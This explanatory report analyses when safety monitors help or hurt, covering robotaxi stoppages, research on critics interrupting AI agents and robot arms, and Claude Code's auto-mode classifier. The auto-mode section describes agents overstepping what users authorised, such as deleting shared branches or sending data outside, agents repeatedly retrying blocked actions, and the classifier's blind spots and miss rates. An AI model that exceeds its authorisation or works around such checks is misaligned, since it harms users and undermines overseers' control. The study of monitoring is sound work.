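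A time limit would help with all of these problems. A car that has waited a minute without an answer could cross cautiously, as at a four-way stop, or turn off and park. It would need to choose in advance, without help, which is safer at that junction.

### What Waymo changed, and why it had been cautious

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. The checks were sensible, because entering a junction at the wrong moment can kill someone, while a short wait does almost no harm if only a few cars are requesting confirmation. The four-way-stop rule can also be wrong, for instance when police are directing traffic, as they were that evening.

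Waiting did more harm as the fleet grew, and Waymo has since adjusted the checks. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. In the example above, an alert after 10 minutes would come when 157 cars were waiting instead of nearly 400. Waymo also told city officials that it had increased training for its hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing problems.

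These changes reduce false alarms, but they also remove a human check from many crossings. If one crossing in 100,000 is dangerous and a remote worker would have caught it, the company avoids many short delays but allows a rare collision. That may well be worthwhile in a blackout, when long delays can hold up ambulances, but the 7,000 crossings on 20 December are too few to show that. Even if all of them were safe, the true rate of dangerous crossings could be as high as about 1 in 2,300.

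Regulators had trouble getting the figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative told the utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. When city supervisors questioned the company in March, it apologised for the disruption but would not say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

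### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over, and that some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the cars.

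A hundred cars that depend on the same software or servers can all break down in the same minute, which almost never happens to a hundred human drivers. One stopped car may be acceptable because traffic can flow around it and a recovery crew can reach it, so an assessment of a single car misses the danger of many stopping at once. After a Baidu outage, China's government suspended new licences for autonomous cars and told local authorities to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

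San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idled in the gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. A waiting car still uses power, so standing still is safe only until the battery runs out, after which the car cannot move even if told to.

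The mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked California for statewide standards, including a working override for emergency crews and proof that robotaxi fleets can handle large incidents. In a letter described in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides on Waymo's cars had not worked as designed on 4 July. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on lessons from its rides there.

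In November, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Waymo paused its service that day. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that when more storms approached the following week, the company paused service before they arrived, starting at 4 am on 23 November. Keeping the cars at the depot prevents them from blocking streets and avoids the problem of finding a safe place to stop.

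It also leaves people without transport, possibly when they need it most. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that cities might sometimes keep robotaxis away from big events as a stopgap, but could not rely on this permanently, because a night-shift janitor still has to get home and an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.

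## Experiments on interrupted AI agents and robot arms: when intervening does worse than doing nothing

Nobody knows how many collisions Waymo's confirmation checks prevented during the San Francisco blackout, because the blackout can't be rerun without them. In a simulation, researchers can run the same task with and without a monitor, then count the failures it prevented and the successes it ruined. Several groups did this in 2026 with AI agents and robot arms. Monitors that predicted failure well often led to worse results than having no monitor.

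### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a critic, a small language model that monitors an agent and estimates the probability that it will fail. They trained the critic on thousands of steps from earlier runs, each labeled by whether the run succeeded. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a failed run is given a higher estimated risk of failure than one from a successful run, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

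When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, it triggered one of two backup actions. A rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place but told the agent that it might lead to failure. The critic could intervene up to three times per task.

Three agents answered 100 questions that required combining facts from several documents. These are their average success rates over repeated rounds:

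| Agent | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

Rollbacks lowered MiniMax's performance by 26 points and did not lower GLM's. The critic was a little less accurate on MiniMax (AUROC 0.90, against 0.97 on GLM), but it interrupted all three agents about equally often, 2.4 to 2.8 times per task. The agents seem to have differed mainly in how they reacted to the interruptions.

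Whenever the critic turned a success into a failure, the agent would otherwise have finished correctly within its first two steps. For example, when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the right answer immediately, but the critic interrupted it and it began to search. The critic then interrupted the search, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 46.1% of its runs with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it.

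Better targeting would not have helped much. When Vasudev and colleagues interrupted Qwen at random steps, as often as the critic did, it succeeded on 49% of the questions, compared with 51% when the critic chose the steps. They also estimated that a perfect critic, which interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points, because most failing runs still failed after a rollback. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, but it would have taken twice the computation and required a perfect judge to pick the better result.

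The critic was a very small model that gave a generic warning, so a stronger monitor that explained the problem might rescue more runs. However, having the agent's own model write more detailed warnings had mixed results. Qwen did somewhat better than with the generic message, but MiniMax's success rate fell further, to 24.7%.

### The disruption and recovery rule

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a monitor. Let r be the share of those failures that the monitor rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. Rescues add pr to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − p)d, so:

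change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

The monitor helps if pr is greater than (1 − p)d. Adding pd to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, or:

p > d / (r + d)

A monitor that rescues and disrupts at equal rates helps only if the agent fails more than half its tasks. If the agent fails one task in ten, the rescue rate r must be more than nine times the disruption rate d for the monitor to help. A helpful monitor can therefore become harmful as the agent improves, even if r and d stay the same.

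The rule also gives a minimum disruption rate for MiniMax. Its success rate fell by 26 points from 64%, so the critic disrupted at least 0.26 / 0.64, or 41%, of the tasks MiniMax would have completed alone. If the critic rescued any tasks MiniMax would have failed, it must have disrupted even more.

ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, shows the opposite case. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time without the critic. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The threshold is therefore:

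0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

Since 89% is above the threshold, the critic should help, and the formula predicts by how much:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

This is a gain of 4.5 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, a gain of 2.8 points. In the pilot, the critic ruined more than half of the tasks that the agent would have completed on its own. It still raised the overall success rate, but only because there were so few of those tasks.

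Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying a monitor. Fifty tasks can be enough when the agent nearly always fails, because the result then depends mostly on r, the share of failures the critic rescues, and there are plenty of failures to estimate it from. With a failure rate p of 89% and r at 12%, the critic would do no net harm unless it disrupted more than 97% of the successes. If the agent usually succeeds, the pilot would measure d, the share of successes disrupted, well but would include too few failures to estimate r reliably.

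Both rates partly reflect chance. If an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, rerunning it without a monitor would turn half its failures into successes and half its successes into failures. These changes cancel out in the total, so the rule still gives the right answer for the pilot tasks. But it can mislead when r and d come from one set of tasks and the failure rate comes from another.

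The rule also gives every task equal weight, which is reasonable for trivia questions and simulated chores, where a failure has no consequences beyond the task itself. A threshold for agents that can do severe harm has to give more weight to the failures that a monitor prevents.

### Hard tasks and passing errors

A monitor can have a high AUROC without detecting anything wrong with the run it is monitoring. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) point out that a coding agent can fail because the problem is hard, the model is weak, or the particular attempt went badly. Retrying with the same model mostly helps with bad attempts.

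The researchers examined seven models' attempts to fix 500 software problems. One of their scores used only the share of 16 other models that had failed on the same problem, and its AUROC was 0.92. AUROC compares failed attempts with successful ones, and 99.66% of the pairs involved two different problems, so recognising the hard problems was almost enough for a high AUROC. Predictors based on the agents' work reached only about 0.62, and adding them did not measurably improve predictions made from the problem's difficulty and the model's identity.

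An alarm from such a predictor mostly means that the problem is hard, so a second attempt will probably fail too. Yet there are many bad attempts to rescue. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem. Most of the predictors were simple text classifiers, and a better one might find the bad attempts. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 also came from comparing different tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

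Even a real error may not need an intervention, because agents often correct themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using computers and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, recognised the mistake at the next step and later restarted the search.

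On desktop tasks, agents fixed 54.8% of their errors, so a monitor that intervened immediately would have done so needlessly more than half the time. On web tasks, they fixed 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its errors on the desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If this trend continues, more early interventions will be needless.

Waiting makes sense for a mistyped airport code but not for an email to the wrong person, which nobody can take back. A monitor can also try to predict which errors will persist. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that caught 64% of the persistent errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 72% of its alarms were correct. They did not test any interventions, so the study does not show how many persistent errors a monitor could have fixed.

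### Trying every option from the same point

A monitor that can intervene has to compare the likely result of intervening with the likely result of letting the agent continue. The probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues. For example, two agents may both be almost certain to fail if they continue, but a stronger model could rescue one while nothing could rescue the other.

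Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this difference by replaying agents' runs in ALFWorld. They recorded a run, repeated its steps up to a chosen point, and checked that the replay matched the original. From that point, they separately tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Each option started from the same situation, so any difference in the results came from the choice itself, apart from some chance variation.

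They scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, then subtracted 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each further step. Suppose the agent would fail after 10 more steps, while the expert would succeed after 10. Continuing scores −1.10 and handing off scores 0.85. If the expert would also fail after 10 steps, handing off scores −1.15, and quitting is best with a score of 0.

Regret is the gap between the scores of the best option and the option chosen. Quitting has a regret of 0.85 at the first point and zero at the second, while handing off has a regret of zero at the first and 1.15 at the second. A monitor that uses only the risk of failure has to treat both points alike, so it must get one wrong.

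In the main comparison, the researchers trained two monitors that differed only in what they predicted. Both used the same 26 pieces of information about the run, the same learning method and the same procedure for setting thresholds. The monitor that predicted failure had an average regret of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for the one that predicted the score from handing off. On a second set of points, mostly from the middle of runs, the figures were 0.30 and 0.10.

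The reason is clear at the points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, where handing off was the best choice at 46% of them and quitting at 48%.

#### Recalibration does not separate the cases

Developers often try to improve a risk score by calibrating it, so that failures occur in 70% of the cases that score 0.7. Recalibration changes the scores but keeps the cases in the same order. Suppose three cases score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and recalibration changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. A monitor that intervened above 0.7 can now intervene above 0.4, but it will select the same two cases. Those two still have equal scores, even if intervening would rescue only one of them.

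Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with the agents' own reported confidence. Recalibration reduced the average gap between stated and actual probabilities from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret was still 0.318 after they reset the thresholds.

Recalibration can change a monitor's behaviour if the threshold stays fixed. Vasudev and colleagues kept the threshold at 60%, and recalibrating the critic reduced its interventions on GLM by 71% because most of the scores moved below 60%. Raising the threshold instead would have had much the same effect.

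#### A test with a real handoff

The expert program in these experiments used the simulator's built-in planner, which few real systems could match. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another test on 300 new tasks, with the language model GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff. They tested two monitors that decided whether to continue, hand off or quit. One based its decision on the risk of failure, and the other had learned from replays in which the researchers tried all three options.

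| Method | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Failure-risk monitor | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Monitor trained on replays | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |

The monitor trained on replays achieved more successes with fewer handoffs. But its average score was only 0.03 higher than the score for quitting every task after one step, because the scoring penalises a failure as much as it rewards a success. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of better handoffs from the benefit of quitting at the right time.

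The advantage depends on having a backup action worth choosing. When the expert program stopped after two or three steps, the monitor that predicted only the score from handing off did no better than the one that predicted failure. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, monitors trained on replays reduced regret by less than 0.03.

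The method also requires an environment that researchers can restore exactly. They can reset a simulated kitchen as often as they like, but they can't do the same once an agent has emailed a real customer or paid a real bill. Developers of such agents would have to build a realistic simulation before using the method.

### The last recoverable moment

Robots face a deadline as well, because a dropped block may roll out of reach. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this deadline for simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs, saved the simulation's complete state every 8 or 10 steps, and restarted from the saved states 128,340 times.

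After some restarts, the robot continued as before. After others, it first made a short recovery manoeuvre, in which the arm paused, lowered and opened the gripper if necessary, and backed away. The last recoverable moment is the latest saved state from which at least one available option has an estimated 50% or higher chance of finishing the task in the time left. It resembles the time available to a diving aircraft, but the researchers estimated it from repeated trials instead of calculating it from a model of the motion.

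The robot model OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times in the main test. If the robot could only continue, 14 of those runs had a recoverable moment, and half of those moments came at or before step 44 of 220. When the robot could also use the recovery manoeuvre, 34 of the 66 runs had a recoverable moment. In the 13 runs that either option could have saved, the manoeuvre typically extended the deadline for recovery by 40 steps.

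The same manoeuvre made matters worse for a weakened version of the robot model. In one group of 51 failures, 50 had a moment from which the robot could recover if it continued, but only 43 did if it had to perform the manoeuvre first.

Waiting for visible trouble can mean intervening too late. In failures where the robot later dropped the object, the last recoverable moment typically came 34 steps before the drop. When the robot could only continue, every monitor in the study raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the recoverable failures. An alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so the monitors' lateness is less bad than it sounds.

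### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

When a run is beyond recovery, a monitor can still save time by stopping it and resetting the robot for another attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate at which this is no longer worthwhile. They assumed that a typical successful run of 97 steps counted as a tenth of a reset, so each step counted as 0.1 / 97, or about 0.00103, resets.

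A failing run continues until the time limit at step 220, and the robot then needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining steps. A false alarm loses much more, because it stops a run that would have succeeded, and the robot then needs a reset and another attempt. Skipping the rest of the stopped run makes up for part of that loss.

Let S be the saving from each failure that the monitor catches, and L the loss from each false alarm. Let q be the share of failures that it catches and f its false-alarm rate. The monitor breaks even when its total savings equal its total losses:

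p × q × S = (1 − p) × f × L

The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore:

f = p / (1 − p) × qS / L

One monitor gave an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.72% of runs failed. The monitor caught 87.9% of those failures, on average at step 133, so each one saved:

S = 0.00103 × (220 − 133) ≈ 0.0897 resets

Its false alarms came on average at step 61.9, in runs that would have finished at step 116. Completing a task without a monitor cost 0.2972 resets on average, including any repeated attempts. Each false alarm therefore cost:

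L = 1 + 0.2972 − 0.00103 × (116 − 61.9) ≈ 1.241 resets

The break-even rate follows:

f = (0.1372 / 0.8628) × (0.879 × 0.0897) / 1.241 ≈ 1.01%

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In every 100 attempts, the monitor saved about 1.1 resets by stopping failures early and wasted about 7.8 on false alarms. It increased the number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, or 28%.

Even if a detector had recognised every failure at the first step, intervening would have done worse than doing nothing once the false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%. The researchers had set the threshold to give 5% false alarms, but the rate was higher on new runs. For another monitor with the same 5% target, the rate averaged 26.5%. A developer using the formula therefore needs the false-alarm rate measured in new tests, not the target rate.

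Standard accuracy measures did not reveal the problem. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so counting the steps in a run gave an AUROC of 1. The hand-movement monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over complete runs, but only 0.637 over the early part of runs, when stopping would save the most time.

#### A gentler response, and more frequent failures

When the same alarms triggered the less drastic recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset, the extra losses fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, depending on the monitor. Even so, in the two main tests, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise losses instead of to reach a 5% false-alarm rate. In five of eight combinations of monitor and backup action, the threshold with the lowest losses produced no alarms.

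Intervening did help in some tests where failures were more common. In one test, a weakened robot model failed 34% of the time, and a monitor saved 0.043 resets per completed task. This fits the formula, since raising the failure rate from 13.7% to 34% more than triples p / (1 − p), and so more than triples the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still helps.

These results depend on how little harm a failure does in the simulation. Every failure was a timeout that broke nothing, and the researchers chose the penalty for a reset. If each failure also did damage equal to about 0.6 of that penalty, and an alarm always came in time to prevent it, intervening on the hand-movement monitor's alarms would do as well as doing nothing, even at its actual false-alarm rate. A real robot's failure could easily do more damage than that by breaking equipment or injuring someone.

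### Better backup actions

In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, Zhang and Chang (2026) reviewed 348 studies of agents' decision-making components and warned against concluding that accurate monitoring is generally harmful. Several experiments they describe suggest that the effect of intervening depends heavily on the backup action.

In one experiment, warnings about coding agents triggered a restart. The agents solved 66.6% of problems without intervention, 66.8% when they restarted from scratch, and 71.8% when they restarted but kept their earlier edits, so discarding the edits lost nearly all of the benefit.

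In another experiment, agents worked with tools that contained deliberate faults. A monitor that gave warnings along with information about how to recover raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The researchers then gave the same number of warnings at different times and found no detectable difference. The recovery information seems to have mattered more than the timing of the warnings, although the test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

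In a simulation of errors spreading between agents, a monitor without rollback to an earlier checkpoint contained 99.5% of the errors, but the agents completed only 2.6% of their tasks. With rollback, they completed 83.3%.

### Simple checks before an action

*Reason Less, Verify More* applied the deterministic checks to agents that handled airline bookings. The agents' tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even one that broke the airline's rules. Without the checks, 78% of failures produced no error message. Four checks raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

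The disruption and recovery rule explains why a narrow check can succeed where a general critic fails. If an agent is about to cancel a booking that it must not cancel, the cancellation will ruin the task. Blocking it cannot disrupt a run that would have succeeded, so d is close to zero, and so is the threshold d / (r + d). Even a modest recovery rate then produces a gain.

This holds only if the check is right. In an audit of five candidate checks, the cancellation check blocked 161 times, always correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage check blocked 42 times, only twice correctly. A deterministic check can therefore be wrong most of the time, and it will repeat the mistake whenever the same situation arises.

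The checks also did not help everywhere. On shopping tasks where the tools already enforced the rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers wrote the rules and tested them on the same airline tasks.

What a check tests largely determines how often it gives a false alarm. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied agents that read a database record and then act on it, while something else may change the data in between. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data file that has passed validation. A new audit note on the file does not matter, but a failed validation does. The researchers compared three checks on 16 kinds of operation:

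| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Hazards missed among those the rules covered |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the database has changed | 100% | 0% |
| the record itself has changed | 80% | 0% |
| a stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% |

The third check seems clearly best as long as somebody has thought of every condition. The researchers added five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover, and this check missed all five. The two cruder checks caught three of them, because those hazards happened to change the record. All three checks missed the other two, including one in which another job began to use a file just before the agent deleted it. Crude checks therefore offer some protection against dangers that nobody foresaw, but they raise many more false alarms.

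The message sent with a block also affects what the agent does next. On one of the airline tasks, an agent kept repeating blocked requests and failed all five attempts. Zheng and colleagues measured this behaviour in small language models after blocks where no retry would have been safe. Agents that were told only that the record had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy, tried the same action again 48.2% of the time. The rate was 1.6% when agents were told which condition had failed and given the current value.

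## Claude Code's auto mode: blocking one action instead of stopping the agent

The checks on the airline agents guarded against a few known mistakes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run almost any command that a programmer can, so nobody can write a rule for each one. At first, the agent paused for the user's approval before most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a language model reviews the riskier actions instead, and it can block a single action while the agent carries on with the task.

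Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan start in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

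### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. The figure alone doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which suggests they read plans more closely, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

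A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, much as F-16 pilots switched off their ground warnings. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Without auto mode, these users' agents would often have acted with no review.

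### Which actions the monitor reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineering account from March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
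3. A classifier, which is a separate language model, reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier first makes a quick decision on whether to block the action, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data irreversibly or sending internal data outside the company, along with some exceptions. The classifier then has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether it would help with the task. For example, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should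 block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from using them to cause a bad decision. Leaving out the output keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly, but it removes useful facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4821, the classifier may be unable to check whose job that is.

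### What the second check gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it can't reduce misses. Its value depends on how many false alarms it removes for each dangerous action it lets through. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. On average, the first check alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones, while both checks together would block 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. Adding the second check therefore spares the user about 800 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. That seems worthwhile if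 the action would lose an afternoon's work, but not if it would delete a customer database.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first check, so the 6.6% probably understates that check's true miss rate. The cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. In a test on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the second check raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

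In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a set of proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Deny and continue

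When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed, without trying to get around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". It makes false alarms much less disruptive, because each one typically leads to a single retry instead of ending the run.

The difference grows with the length of the run. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one in 200 reviewed actions is:

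1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If every block ended the run, a harmless task with 200 reviewed actions would take 2.2 attempts on average, and one with 1,000 would take about 55. With the first check alone, about one 200-action run in 50 million would finish. Under deny and continue, a 200-action run has 0.8 false blocks on average and usually finishes.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. In the March version, it terminated unattended runs at that point because there was no user to ask.

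Anthropic has since changed this. According to its later documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, an unattended run that reaches either limit continues without the blocked action. This keeps a mistaken classifier from ending a long run, but it also removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. In November, Anthropic (2026) added an optional setting that extends deny-and-continue to permission prompts. When it is on, Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise wait for a human, and the agent continues.

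Version 2.1.208 also changed the refusal message. In most sessions, the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation. That could make a false block more disruptive, since the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested often repeated a blocked action after a vague refusal. Claude is much more capable than those models, so the effect on it may be smaller.

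### Why false blocks tend to come together

The 55% figure assumes that false blocks are independent, which is unlikely. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories already connected to it. If a company keeps its build files on a storage service that nobody has listed as trusted, the classifier may block every upload there.

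Claude Code also reuses some decisions. If the classifier refuses a network connection in an unattended run, the refusal generally applies to the same address and port for the rest of the run. This saves time, but a mistaken refusal can also block later connections that should have been allowed.

Suppose the average false-alarm rate is still 0.4%, but after one false block, the next action has a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too. Over 200 actions, the chance of at least one false block falls from 55% to about 33%, but the chance of three in a row, which is enough to reach the limit, rises from about 1 in 80,000 to nearly 1 in 10.

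Three blocks in a row are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but the fault may lie with either the agent or the monitor. A human can usually work out which. Terminating the run treats the agent as the problem. If the real cause is a missing entry in the list of trusted services, the next run will probably fail in the same place, and adding that entry once would prevent the repeated failures.

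We can't tell from customer figures how strongly false blocks cluster. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts from one team at Gusto, a software company, included a denial. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of containing one. The sessions may have been short, or the blocks may have clustered in a few of them. Some of the denials were also presumably correct.

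### What a terminated run leaves behind

Suppose an agent is updating a web service. It shuts down the old version, changes the database's layout, and then tries to start the new version. If the classifier blocks the last step and Claude Code ends the run, the service stays down, and restarting the old version won't help because it can't read the new layout. As with the interrupted bank transfer, the harm comes from stopping partway, and here no database transaction covers all the steps.

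Under deny and continue, the agent can restore the old layout and restart the old version, or at least tell the user what it has left unfinished. But auto mode blocks changes to a live database by default. If the classifier also blocks the repair, the service will stay down even if the agent keeps running.

Auto mode treats several commands joined into one line as a single action, so a block stops all of them before the first one runs. This helps when the agent submits related steps together, but it doesn't affect steps the agent took earlier.

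A monitor can also undo a command it blocks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the proposed command there with the network disconnected, and gives a reviewing model a summary of what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. This removes all of the command's changes to the workspace and keeps those from earlier commands, but it can't reverse effects outside the workspace.

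This also gives the reviewer better evidence. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the project's scripts. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 dangerous tasks and 102 harmless ones that looked identical from the request and the command. Their monitor falsely blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. Of the dangerous tasks, 7.8% ended in harm with their monitor and 62.7% with auto mode. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and another company's model as the agent, so these are not the error rates of Claude Code as Anthropic supplies it. Both monitors used the same reviewing model, so the gap probably comes mostly from what each reviewer could read.

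### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and asked them to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

Testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate.

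The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well an engineer would review changes to a live system. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for either side, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also didn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the 89% is less precise than 1,053 trials would suggest.

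A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

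This is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But auto mode also lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions, which may give it more opportunities to do damage.

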